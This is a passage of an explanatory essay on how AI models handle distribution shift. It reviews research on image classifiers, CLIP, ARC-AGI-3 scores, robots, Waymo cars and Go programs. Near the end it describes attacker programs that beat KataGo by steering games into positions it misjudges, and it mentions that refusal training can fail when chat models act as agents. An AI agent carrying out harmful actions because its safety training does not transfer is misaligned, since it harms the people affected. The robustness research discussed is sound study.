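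*-CFQ* (2020) varied the data instead, training models of a fixed size for a fixed number of steps on increasingly large sets of questions to translate into database queries. More data continued to help with new combinations, but they remained difficult at every dataset size. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) found that the kind of combination matters. Larger language models were better at doing two tasks at once if each task concerned a separate part of the input. This is a fairly easy form of recombination because the tasks don't interfere with each other.

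### Filling gaps and leaving the range

Most of these results are consistent if we distinguish recombination from extrapolation. In recombination, every part of the test case occurred in training and only the combination is new. In extrapolation, some quantity exceeds its range in training, as the speed of the faster balls did.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence about the boundary. They trained the network on sets of 200,000 videos that left out a middle range of speeds, then tested it on that range. When the training speeds ran only from 1 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4, the network tended to speed up or slow down a ball of intermediate speed until it resembled the training balls. When they narrowed the gap, or included some of the missing speeds without adding videos, the network got most of the intermediate speeds right. In the collision task, they removed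 blocks of starting speeds for the two balls. The error was about as low as for familiar speeds when training cases surrounded the missing block, but large when the block lay beyond the outermost training cases.

All the missing speeds were outside the support of the training distribution, but the network handled many of them. A gap in the training data is therefore much less serious when training cases surround it. This was also true of the new tasks that Raventós's team used, since their coefficients lay among those of thousands of training tasks.

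Zhao's results fit less well, because the models failed on shift–shift even though it recombines familiar operations. They failed despite having seen three of the four possible pairs, whereas Kang's network saw only six of 70 sets of objects and still produced plausible videos for a third of the new ones. The difference is partly due to scoring, since a plausible video is an easier target than an exactly correct string. But the number of different combinations may matter more than the share. A network can easily store three separate routines, one for each pair, without learning the operations as independent parts. Storing 33,000 price lists, by contrast, is much harder than learning to solve for the prices.

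Two further findings by Raventós and colleagues agree with this explanation. Larger networks, which can memorise more tasks, needed more variety before they switched to the general method. Networks trained with stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder, needed less. The explanation is still a conjecture for the letter puzzles, but one could test it by training the same models on pairs drawn from fifty operations instead of two.

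Developers can also widen the range of the training data so that the model fills gaps within it instead of extrapolating beyond it. Zhao and colleagues improved performance on new string lengths by changing how they packed the training text, so that the model trained on a range of lengths instead of one. But developers have to know in advance which quantity will vary and how far, and according to the coverage argument, nobody can fully know this for an open-ended task.

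### Small models and large ones

All these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and larger models might have abilities that these lack. The video networks had at most 456 million parameters, and the orbit network had 109 million.

Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether increasing model size alone helps with distribution shift. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned two openly available language models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. As the test cases moved further from the training data, performance declined in much the same way across model sizes. Larger models learned the familiar cases faster but were no better on the distant ones.

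Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a model pretrained on web videos, on the constant-speed task. Its error was 0.051 inside the trained range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own 89.5-million-parameter network. They attribute its higher errors to the large difference between web videos and plain moving shapes.

These replies only partly answer the objection, because a large commercial model has much broader training as well as more parameters. In the tests with pretrained models, the final training was as narrow as before, and it may have overwritten some of what the models had learned in pretraining. If breadth is what matters, experiments on small models with narrow training data should be a poor guide to how well a broadly trained model handles new cases, though they remain good evidence that more parameters and more data can't make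 up for missing breadth.

Video models have improved a lot since Kang's experiments. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) cites Google's Veo-3, which can generate a basketball that bounces downstairs, obeying gravity, conserving momentum and deforming realistically on impact. But bouncing balls are common in videos, so the example can't show whether the model could correctly generate a motion absent from its training data. Text prompts also make it harder to tell what a model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because it captures the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt described the fall.

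*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current video models have learned regularities, such as the tendency of objects to fall, but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. It leaves open whether a model can ever learn enough from watching videos or must also act on the world and observe the results.

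## Comparisons across many trained models

Researchers often study how broadly trained models cope with new conditions by giving many existing models a matched pair of tests. Both tests ask the same kind of question, but the first uses data like the training data and the second uses data from a different place or year, or in a different style. If the gap between the two scores is smaller for models that score higher on the first test, then progress on ordinary data is also reducing the performance lost to distribution shift.

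Testing a model takes far less compute than training one, so a single study can cover hundreds of models. The drawback is that the models usually differ in design, size and training data all at once.

### Robustness beyond accuracy

Better models tend to do better on both tests, so a high score on shifted data doesn't mean that a model is unusually good at handling shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. They tested 204 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. From 78 models with ordinary training, they estimated β(x), the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model with accuracy x on the ordinary test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

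$$\rho = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Classifier | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Expected on shifted test | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 72% | 68% | +4 |
| B | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| C | 70% | 61% | 56% | +5 |

B gets more of the shifted pictures right than A, but only as many as we would expect from its ordinary accuracy. C has the highest effective robustness but the lowest score on both tests, so there is no reason to prefer it. Taori and colleagues found real cases like C among networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to an image. On a test with neighbouring frames of a video, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the training typically made a network less accurate on the shifted frames.

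One of the shifted tests, ImageNet-V2, uses new photographs that researchers gathered by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on the old and new photographs, but every ordinary classifier did worse on the new ones. A classifier's accuracy on the old photographs predicted its accuracy on the new ones almost perfectly, and most techniques for making models more robust did not change this relationship.

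Larger and more varied training sets were the main exception, but the gains were small and uneven. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures was 1.5 points above the trend, and one trained on 11,000 classes of picture, instead of the usual 1,000, was 2.1 points above it. Of two networks trained on the same Google collection of 300 million pictures, one was 1.1 points above the trend and the other was 0.23 points below it. The number of pictures alone therefore doesn't determine how far a network is from the trend, but four networks of different designs are too few to show what does.

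### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity in other kinds of shift, using more than 3,000 models. They plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on unshifted data, stretching both axes so that 100 per cent lies infinitely far away. On many pairs of tests, the models fell close to a straight line. In one case, they took 162 models trained to classify satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 to 2018, counting only the region of the world where each model did worst. A line still accounted for 98 per cent of the variation among the models.

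They then varied the amount of training data by training models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. The subsets contained between 1 and 80 per cent of the images. Models trained on less data did worse on both tests but stayed on the same line. More data from the same distribution therefore improved performance under shift, but only as much as one would expect from any other change that raised ordinary accuracy equally.

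Does the gap close, then? It depends on how one measures the gap. Suppose that ten times as much data halves the ordinary error, and that the line puts accuracy on the shifted test 0.4 units lower on the stretched scale, which uses standard deviations of a bell curve:

| Training images | Ordinary error | Shifted error | Gap in points | Shifted error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20.0% | 32.9% | 12.9 | 1.6 |
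| 100,000 | 10.0% | 18.9% | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 5.0% | 10.7% | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 million | 2.5% | 5.9% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The gap in percentage points shrinks by about three quarters, but the shifted error becomes a larger multiple of the ordinary one. Bringing the shifted error down to 5 per cent takes about 20 times as much data as bringing the ordinary error down to 5 per cent. In this example, more data would eventually overcome the shift, but diminishing returns mean it would take a very large amount. The line for real models can have a different slope, and it may not continue past the best model tested so far.

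Some shifts do not produce a linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital that used different stains and imaging equipment. Models that were right 95 per cent of the time on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the result more predictable. A hospital that wants to buy such a system can therefore infer almost nothing from a good score elsewhere.

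### A hundred pretrained models

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, are much more optimistic about scale. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models, ranging from 3 million to 600 million parameters, on some styles of picture and tested them on another. One of their datasets, OfficeHome, shows everyday objects in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally did better on the unfamiliar style.

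They compared the best of these models with ResNet-50, an older network, using the best published algorithm for coping with distribution shift.

| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best algorithm | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

On OfficeHome, choosing a better pretrained model gained 22.7 points, compared with 2 points from the special algorithm. But the best model was larger than ResNet-50, had a different design and was pretrained on about 14 million images, so the 22.7 points can't be attributed to extra data alone. Naganuma and colleagues also compared models of the same design pretrained on different datasets, and those pretrained on larger datasets did better.

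The result conflicts less with *Accuracy on the Line* than it seems to. Naganuma and colleagues report accuracy on shifted data without subtracting what ordinary accuracy would predict. In their experiments, the two accuracies were highly correlated once the models were reasonably good, so much of the improvement on shifted data could come from higher ordinary accuracy. It is still an improvement for someone who needs a model to recognise objects in cartoons, whether or not it counts as robustness.

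The larger models were also better calibrated: their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Under distribution shift this may be as useful as accuracy, because a person can check the model's answer when it is, for example, only 55 per cent confident about a strange picture.

### What CLIP trained on

CLIP departed most clearly from the usual trend. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web, and it can classify a picture without fine-tuning by finding the label whose text matches best. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with an ordinary classifier that had the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76.2 per cent. On sketches of the same classes, CLIP got 60.2 per cent right and the ordinary classifier 25.2 per cent. The difference was smaller on ImageNet-V2, where CLIP got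 70.1 per cent and the ordinary classifier 64.3 per cent.

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that comparing it with them could not explain its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes by varying them: the size of the training set, its composition, the training objective, the use of captions in training, and the use of text labels in testing. The composition of the training set accounted for most of the robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

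A training set taken from the whole web contains plenty of sketches, so CLIP may do well on them because it has seen the style before, not because it copes with new styles. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by removing the training pictures that most closely resembled the test pictures. A CLIP model trained on the rest still did well, so near-copies of the test pictures were not the main reason for its success. However, the pruned training set still contained other drawings and paintings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they trained a CLIP model only on natural photographs, and it did much worse on drawings and other renditions.

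These two results are consistent because CLIP doesn't need to have seen a drawing that closely resembles the test image, but it benefits greatly from having seen drawings. Much of its apparent success outside the training distribution was within that distribution, which is very broad. This is good enough for a user who wants to classify drawings, but it gives less reason to expect CLIP to succeed with a style that the web doesn't contain.

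### Two kinds of failure

Even broad pretraining helps much more with some distribution shifts than with others. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning them on ImageNet. On sketches, some models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness, including the largest, which had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images.

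They explain the difference by distinguishing failures to extrapolate from failures caused by bias in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a network to tell cats from dogs, using only pictures taken in daylight. The network has to extrapolate to pictures taken at night, because they are outside the support of the fine-tuning distribution. If 90 per cent of the cats in the fine-tuning set are indoors and 90 per cent of the dogs are outdoors, the network may also rely partly on the background and so make mistakes on indoor dogs, even though the set includes some and they are therefore within the support. Pretraining helps with the night pictures but hardly at all with the indoor dogs.

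This may seem backwards, since one would expect a case outside the support to be the harder one to fix. A small model shows why it happens. Let the model add up two clues, each multiplied by a weight:

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Here x₁ describes the background and x₂ describes the glow of an animal's eyes in the dark. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its clue. In the daylight pictures used for fine-tuning, x₂ is always zero, so w₂ never changes and the model keeps whatever it learned about glowing eyes in pretraining. But these pictures fully determine the best value of w₁, so the model reaches that value wherever it starts and relies on the background as much as a model without pretraining would.

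Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved a general version of this for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, and then checked it on neural networks. When they turned the test pictures upside down or gave them an unfamiliar tint, pretrained networks did much better than expected from their ordinary accuracy. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when they used a tint that had matched the right answer in training but no longer did, or when they changed how common each class was. Real shifts usually mix both kinds, so they also trained a classifier to sort the pictures in several shifted tests into those that could have come from ImageNet and those that couldn't. The rule seemed to hold there too.

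If this is right, a developer with a biased fine-tuning set won't solve the problem by choosing a model with more pretraining data. A small, carefully chosen fine-tuning set may be better. In one experiment, a pretrained network fine-tuned to classify hair colour on 64 pictures without the usual bias was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole of a large collection of celebrity photographs. But these results concern fully fine-tuned models. CLIP without fine-tuning, or a prompted language model, doesn't pick up a narrow bias from fine-tuning data, though it may have biases from pretraining.

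### Counting concepts

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) examined the contents of the pretraining data more directly in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. "Zero-shot" means testing a model on a task without giving it examples of that task. The researchers listed 4,029 concepts, mostly things one might see in a picture, from 27 tests and counted how often each one occurred in five pretraining collections. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also found the concept in the picture.

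Across 34 models, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. Suppose that every tenfold increase in frequency adds ten percentage points. A model that recognises a bird 40 per cent of the time with 1,000 training pictures would then need 10,000 to reach 50 per cent and a million to reach 70. Collecting ten times as many pictures of everything would add ten points to each concept, and the next ten points would require another tenfold increase. Models also did poorly on a new test that the researchers made from 290 rare concepts. Hutter's trainee also struggles with rare faults, but it learns each one from a single case, while CLIP improves at a concept gradually.

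The result is strong evidence that frequency matters, but the word "exponential" in the title makes it sound worse than it is. Any learner whose error falls as a power law with a small exponent also needs many times more data for each further improvement. The log-linear trend must also break down at some point, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Common concepts may be easier for other reasons, such as people labelling pictures of them more carefully. The researchers controlled for the similarity between training and test pictures, but comparing existing models can't completely rule out such explanations.

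Later work by some of the same researchers is more encouraging. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images with combinations of objects that never occurred in pretraining. The frequencies of the individual objects accurately predicted CLIP's performance. A model that has seen many elephants and many skateboards may therefore recognize an elephant on a skateboard without having seen the two together. That would greatly reduce the data needed, because there are far more combinations than objects.

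### Other text and later text

Similar lines appear when researchers compare language models' losses on different collections of text, as in Kaplan's early tests on books and Wikipedia. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one feature of the models at a time to find out what determines the line. The models moved to a different line when the pretraining data changed, but mostly stayed on the same one when their size or training settings did. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different type of network, had a limited effect.

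This agrees with Lourie's finding that the apparent effect of pretraining data depends on which text one uses to measure the loss. In practice, a developer who wants better performance on legal documents can expect more computing to move her model further along its present line, while changing the mixture of text may move it onto a better line.

No mixture of existing text includes what people will write next year. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of how developers should keep a language model up to date as text changes over time. It uses 114 successive snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, totaling 2.9 trillion tokens. The researchers trained models on the snapshots in order and tested them on text from different dates, including web pages, Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and documentation for programming tools.

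Li and colleagues compared training a new model from scratch on everything collected so far with continuing to train an existing model on new snapshots, mixed with a fixed share of older text. Continued training could reach a similar loss on general web pages with 2.6 times less compute. The older text mattered there because it stopped the model from forgetting. It mattered less in some specialised subjects, where old answers may be out of date. The best amount of old text therefore depends on how fast the subject changes, which a single average over the web would hide.

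### Games with unknown rules

The tests described so far change the pictures or the text but keep the task the same. The ARC-AGI tests, run by the non-profit ARC Prize, instead present tasks meant to be unfamiliar, and solvers have to work out the rules themselves. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

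A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes. If a good human player needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent of the points. If it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. A model that finished every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the human would score 63 per cent, so a score of 63 per cent doesn't necessarily mean the model failed 37 per cent of the games.

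The best score at the launch was first reported as 0.37 per cent, which ARC Prize revised to 0.50 per cent in April. By the summer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, according to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent in September under the same standard conditions.

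ARC Prize scored the models on games it does not publish, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of the levels. It is now very hard to argue that a pretrained model has a fixed limit on novelty, so that it always fails when the rules are new. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. However, the games use only basic notions that most people share, so a solver has to combine familiar ideas in new ways but needs no unfamiliar knowledge. They are also closed worlds with fixed rules, which makes them much easier than running a shop.

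The improvement can't be credited to pretraining data alone either, because scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep notes as it plays. Its alternative harness instead preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
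|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the same parameters in both columns, so its fivefold improvement did not come from training. The higher score comes from OpenAI's own run, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

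The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness explains the step from 62.7 to 99.9, but GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help and reached only 38.3, so the newer model must also be better. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the test, reasonably objects to harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Scores from the harnesses he rejects can be very misleading. With one built by hand for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

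Later training probably also contributed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public. The company could have hired people to annotate similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and the discovery of rules. This is conjecture, since Anthropic has not explained the gain, but results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, offer some support. Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

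If that explanation is right, some of the improvement came from moving the training distribution closer to the test. Opus 5 had not been trained on ARC Prize's hidden games, but it may have been trained on similar ones. OpenAI's pretraining loss was also falling during 2026, so better pretraining may have helped its models. We can't tell from the published scores how much each factor contributed.

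### What the models had already seen

Measuring the effect of distribution shift requires knowing the training distribution. This is fairly easy for ImageNet models but difficult for models trained on a large part of the web, even when the data is public. Naganuma and colleagues excluded models trained on LAION, a collection of billions of web images, from their main comparison because they couldn't rule out that it contained the test images. Other researchers had already found images in LAION resembling the sketches in DomainNet. Including those models would probably have made large datasets look even better, because of overlap with the test data rather than better generalization.

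Companies seldom disclose what their leading language models were trained on, so outsiders can't rule out that the training data included the test questions. Hidden tests reduce this risk. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the organisation's reported top scores on earlier versions of ARC-AGI also came only from unpublished tasks. But the format of the tasks is still known, so companies can make thousands of similar ones for training.

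Overlap between training and test data can distort a whole trend as well as a single score. If newer models have larger training sets, those sets are also more likely to contain the test data, so the performance gap between ordinary and shifted data will appear to close with scale even if the models have become no better at handling shift. Testing hundreds of models doesn't remove this problem, because many of them share the same training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could check how much CLIP's performance depended on drawings by removing them from the training data and retraining the model, but nobody outside OpenAI can do that with GPT-6 Astra.

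## Systems that act in the world: robots, cars, Go programs and software agents

After a robot knocks over a glass, it has to keep working at a wet table, and its errors can then build up as Ross and Bagnell described. To find out how much this matters, researchers have to let robots, cars and software agents (programs that carry out tasks by operating other software) act on their own instead of testing them only on recorded data.

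### More demonstrations or more rooms

Many robots learn to handle objects by imitating people. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a robot gains more from further demonstrations or from demonstrations in more places. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one task, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In another, it placed a computer mouse on its mat, facing forwards. Testers gave each step up to three points, and the total was scaled so that a perfect score was 1.

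In the main experiment, the team collected data in up to 32 environments, each with its own bottle or mouse, and tested the robot in eight new environments with new objects. As the number of environments and objects grew, the shortfall from a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law. The number of demonstrations had no such effect. The robot's performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off, at a point that depended on how many environments the demonstrations came from:

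| Environments, each with its own object | Demonstrations at which performance levelled off |
|---|---|
| 8 | 400 |
| 16 | 800 |
| 32 | 1,600 |

In each case the curve flattened at 50 demonstrations per room. Further demonstrations in the same room helped very little, but demonstrations in a new room still helped. Someone with data from only eight rooms would have seen the curve flatten at 400 demonstrations and might have decided that the robot had enough data. Using several objects in each room also made almost no difference once there were 16 rooms, so Lin and colleagues recommend collecting demonstrations in as many places as possible, with one new object in each.

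Following this advice, four people collected the data for two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. Across all four tasks, the robots succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of trials in new environments. That is impressive with training data from 32 environments, but a robot that fails about one time in ten is not reliable enough to serve drinks in a restaurant. For the mouse task, the score with 32 environments was about 0.93, and the fitted power law predicts that reaching 0.99 would take 1,191, about 37 times as many. The real number may be higher, because the formula assumes that the error can shrink to zero, as the team's six data points were too few to estimate a minimum.

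The robots also relied on pretraining with general images. On the pouring task, a robot with a pretrained vision network scored 0.90, while one with the same network trained from scratch scored 0.03. But when the team left the pretrained network unchanged instead of fine-tuning it on the demonstrations, the robot scored zero. Each robot learned only one task, so the experiment doesn't show how many rooms or tasks a robot would need before it could do something new.

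### Homes the robot had never seen

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a more general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. They took a model pretrained on images and text from the web and trained it to control robots. About 400 hours of the robot data came from two-armed robots on wheels doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first stage of robot training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot and questions about web images.

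To measure how much training data from more homes helps, the company trained separate models on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. It used the same number of unique samples for each model, so only the variety of locations changed. It then tested the robots in mock homes that were not in the training data, where they had to put dishes in a sink, pack items into a drawer, put away laundry and make a bed. Average performance generally improved with the number of locations.

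Black and colleagues also trained a control model on data from the test homes themselves, the comparison recommended above for the speech recogniser in Glasgow. The model trained on 104 other locations did about as well as the control. So on these four tasks, being in an unfamiliar home no longer hurt the robot's performance much, and data from more homes would probably have helped little unless something else improved too.

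This is close to the best evidence in robotics that a dataset can be sufficient, but the result depends on the rest of the training data. When the company left out the data from other robots and the web, the model trained on the 104 locations and the one trained on the test homes both did much worse. A hundred homes were enough only for a model that had already learned a great deal from other data. They were also less adequate for unfamiliar kinds of object. The robot improved more slowly at picking these up than at picking up new examples of familiar kinds, and web data was particularly important for the unfamiliar ones.

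The company then tried the robot in three real homes, where it consistently succeeded at a variety of tasks lasting about two to five minutes. Each result is an average of ten trials, too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. A robot that fails 26 per cent of the time would still succeed in all ten trials about one time in twenty.

The failures that Black and colleagues describe have different causes. Some drawers had unfamiliar handles, a gap in coverage that a wider range of drawers in the training data should help fix. Some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open. Sometimes the robot's arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and sometimes the robot opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. Better planning or memory may help more with the last two problems than training data from a hundred more homes.

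### Robot data in 2026

More recent robot models have trained on far more data and still improve. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising as the pretraining data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with similar trends on three types of robot. The larger datasets probably also contained more varied scenes, so this result doesn't separate the effect of volume from that of variety, which Lin's experiment did.

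Videos of people are cheaper to collect than recordings of robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tests pretraining on first-person videos of people using their hands. When test conditions resembled those of the robot's later training, the success rate was 69.5 per cent without the videos, 71.2 per cent with 100 hours and 80.0 per cent with 10,000 hours. Between 100 and 10,000 hours, each tenfold increase added an average of about 4.4 percentage points. The gains were larger in unfamiliar scenes, so a laboratory that tested its robot only in familiar conditions would have underestimated the value of the extra video.

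Physical Intelligence has also begun to train on its robots' own attempts, including failures. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain that simply adding such data makes a model imitate a mixture of good and bad work. They therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, then prompt the trained model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. They report that the model could fold laundry with a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, about as well as expert human operators controlling that robot for the first time. With someone telling it each step, it could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The results come from the company's own tests, but they are encouraging because the tests involved new combinations of skills as well as new rooms.

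*The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that research on robot scaling has mostly aimed at generalising to more objects, places and tasks, but the data a robot has on handling objects still limits its physical precision. For example, a robot might recognise the socket in any kitchen but miss it with the plug by three millimetres.

### Waymo's simulator and two failures on the road

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has far more recordings than any of these robot projects. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by the company's human safety drivers. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds from the previous five seconds. The loss fell roughly as a power law of the computing used.

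With ten times as much computing, the best results came from making the driving model about 4.3 times larger and training it on 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more examples because some behaviour on the road is rare.

They then fine-tuned the models to drive and tested them in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's actions affect what it encounters next. Each simulation lasted 30 seconds. Some of the other road users followed recordings, and others were simulated drivers that could react. The team counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as a power law as pretraining compute grew.

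This result matters because earlier researchers had often found that models that predicted recordings better didn't drive better in simulation. Baniodeh and colleagues argue that those studies compared models that differed in many ways, whereas theirs changed only the scale. Their result is good evidence that scale can improve driving even when one mistake leads to another. It doesn't isolate the effect of data, since the models grew too. The measure also counts excessive caution and a crash as equal failures, and a simulator includes only what people have thought to record or build.

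The loss curve flattened at the largest scales, but the team could not tell why. The models may have been close to the lowest loss they could reach, or they may have seen the same examples too often. Many examples also overlapped, and the models received only a limited description of each scene.

An accident in Phoenix in December 2023 shows what a large set of recordings can lack. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it lay across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. When Waymo recalled the software in February 2024, it explained that its cars had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the two trucks were pointing in different directions. This looks like a failure of coverage, because vehicles on the road very rarely move at an angle to the way they point. All the cars in a fleet can share the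 same gap in their training, so a second car is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake than a second human driver would be.

Waymo had a different problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when some of its cars stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. According to the company, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. The cars had a suitable rule for dark lights, so the failure was mainly a shortage of staff to answer the requests. More recordings of dark lights might have reduced the number of requests, but so might a change in the threshold for sending them.

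### A Go program with unlimited practice

A program that plays the board game Go can generate unlimited training data by playing against itself. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, trained this way and plays far better than any human. Yet researchers trained an attacking program that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97 per cent of games, even though human amateurs can beat the attacking program. The attacking program wins by creating an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudges.

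In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the practice games (0.08 per cent at first, later a few tenths of a per cent) from positions like those in the attack. For the second, the researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

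In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defender examines before each move. About 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra practice positions, December 2023 | A new kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra practice positions, May 2024 | Variant of the old attack | 65,536 | 56% |
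| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network | Variant of the old attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers in the first and fourth rows needed only about 5 or 6 per cent of the computing that went into the programs they beat.

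Defending against a known attack was fairly easy. With enough search, each defender in the nine rounds learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against the previous attacker. But this skill didn't carry over to variants of the attack that human players find almost identical and no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that always faces an opponent with its own habits is unlikely to explore such positions. If so, more self-play games would help little.

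These attackers deliberately searched for weaknesses and could practise without limit against a defender that didn't change. Ordinary opponents would seldom produce the same positions, so the win rates are a poor guide to everyday play. The defences also made attacks harder, as the 4 per cent in the table shows. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

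### Agents that behave well in chat

After pretraining, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, so failures of this training are evidence about post-training data rather than about the returns to pretraining text. They are still a good example of distribution shift, because companies have taken models trained mainly on conversations and used them as agents that can send emails or change files.

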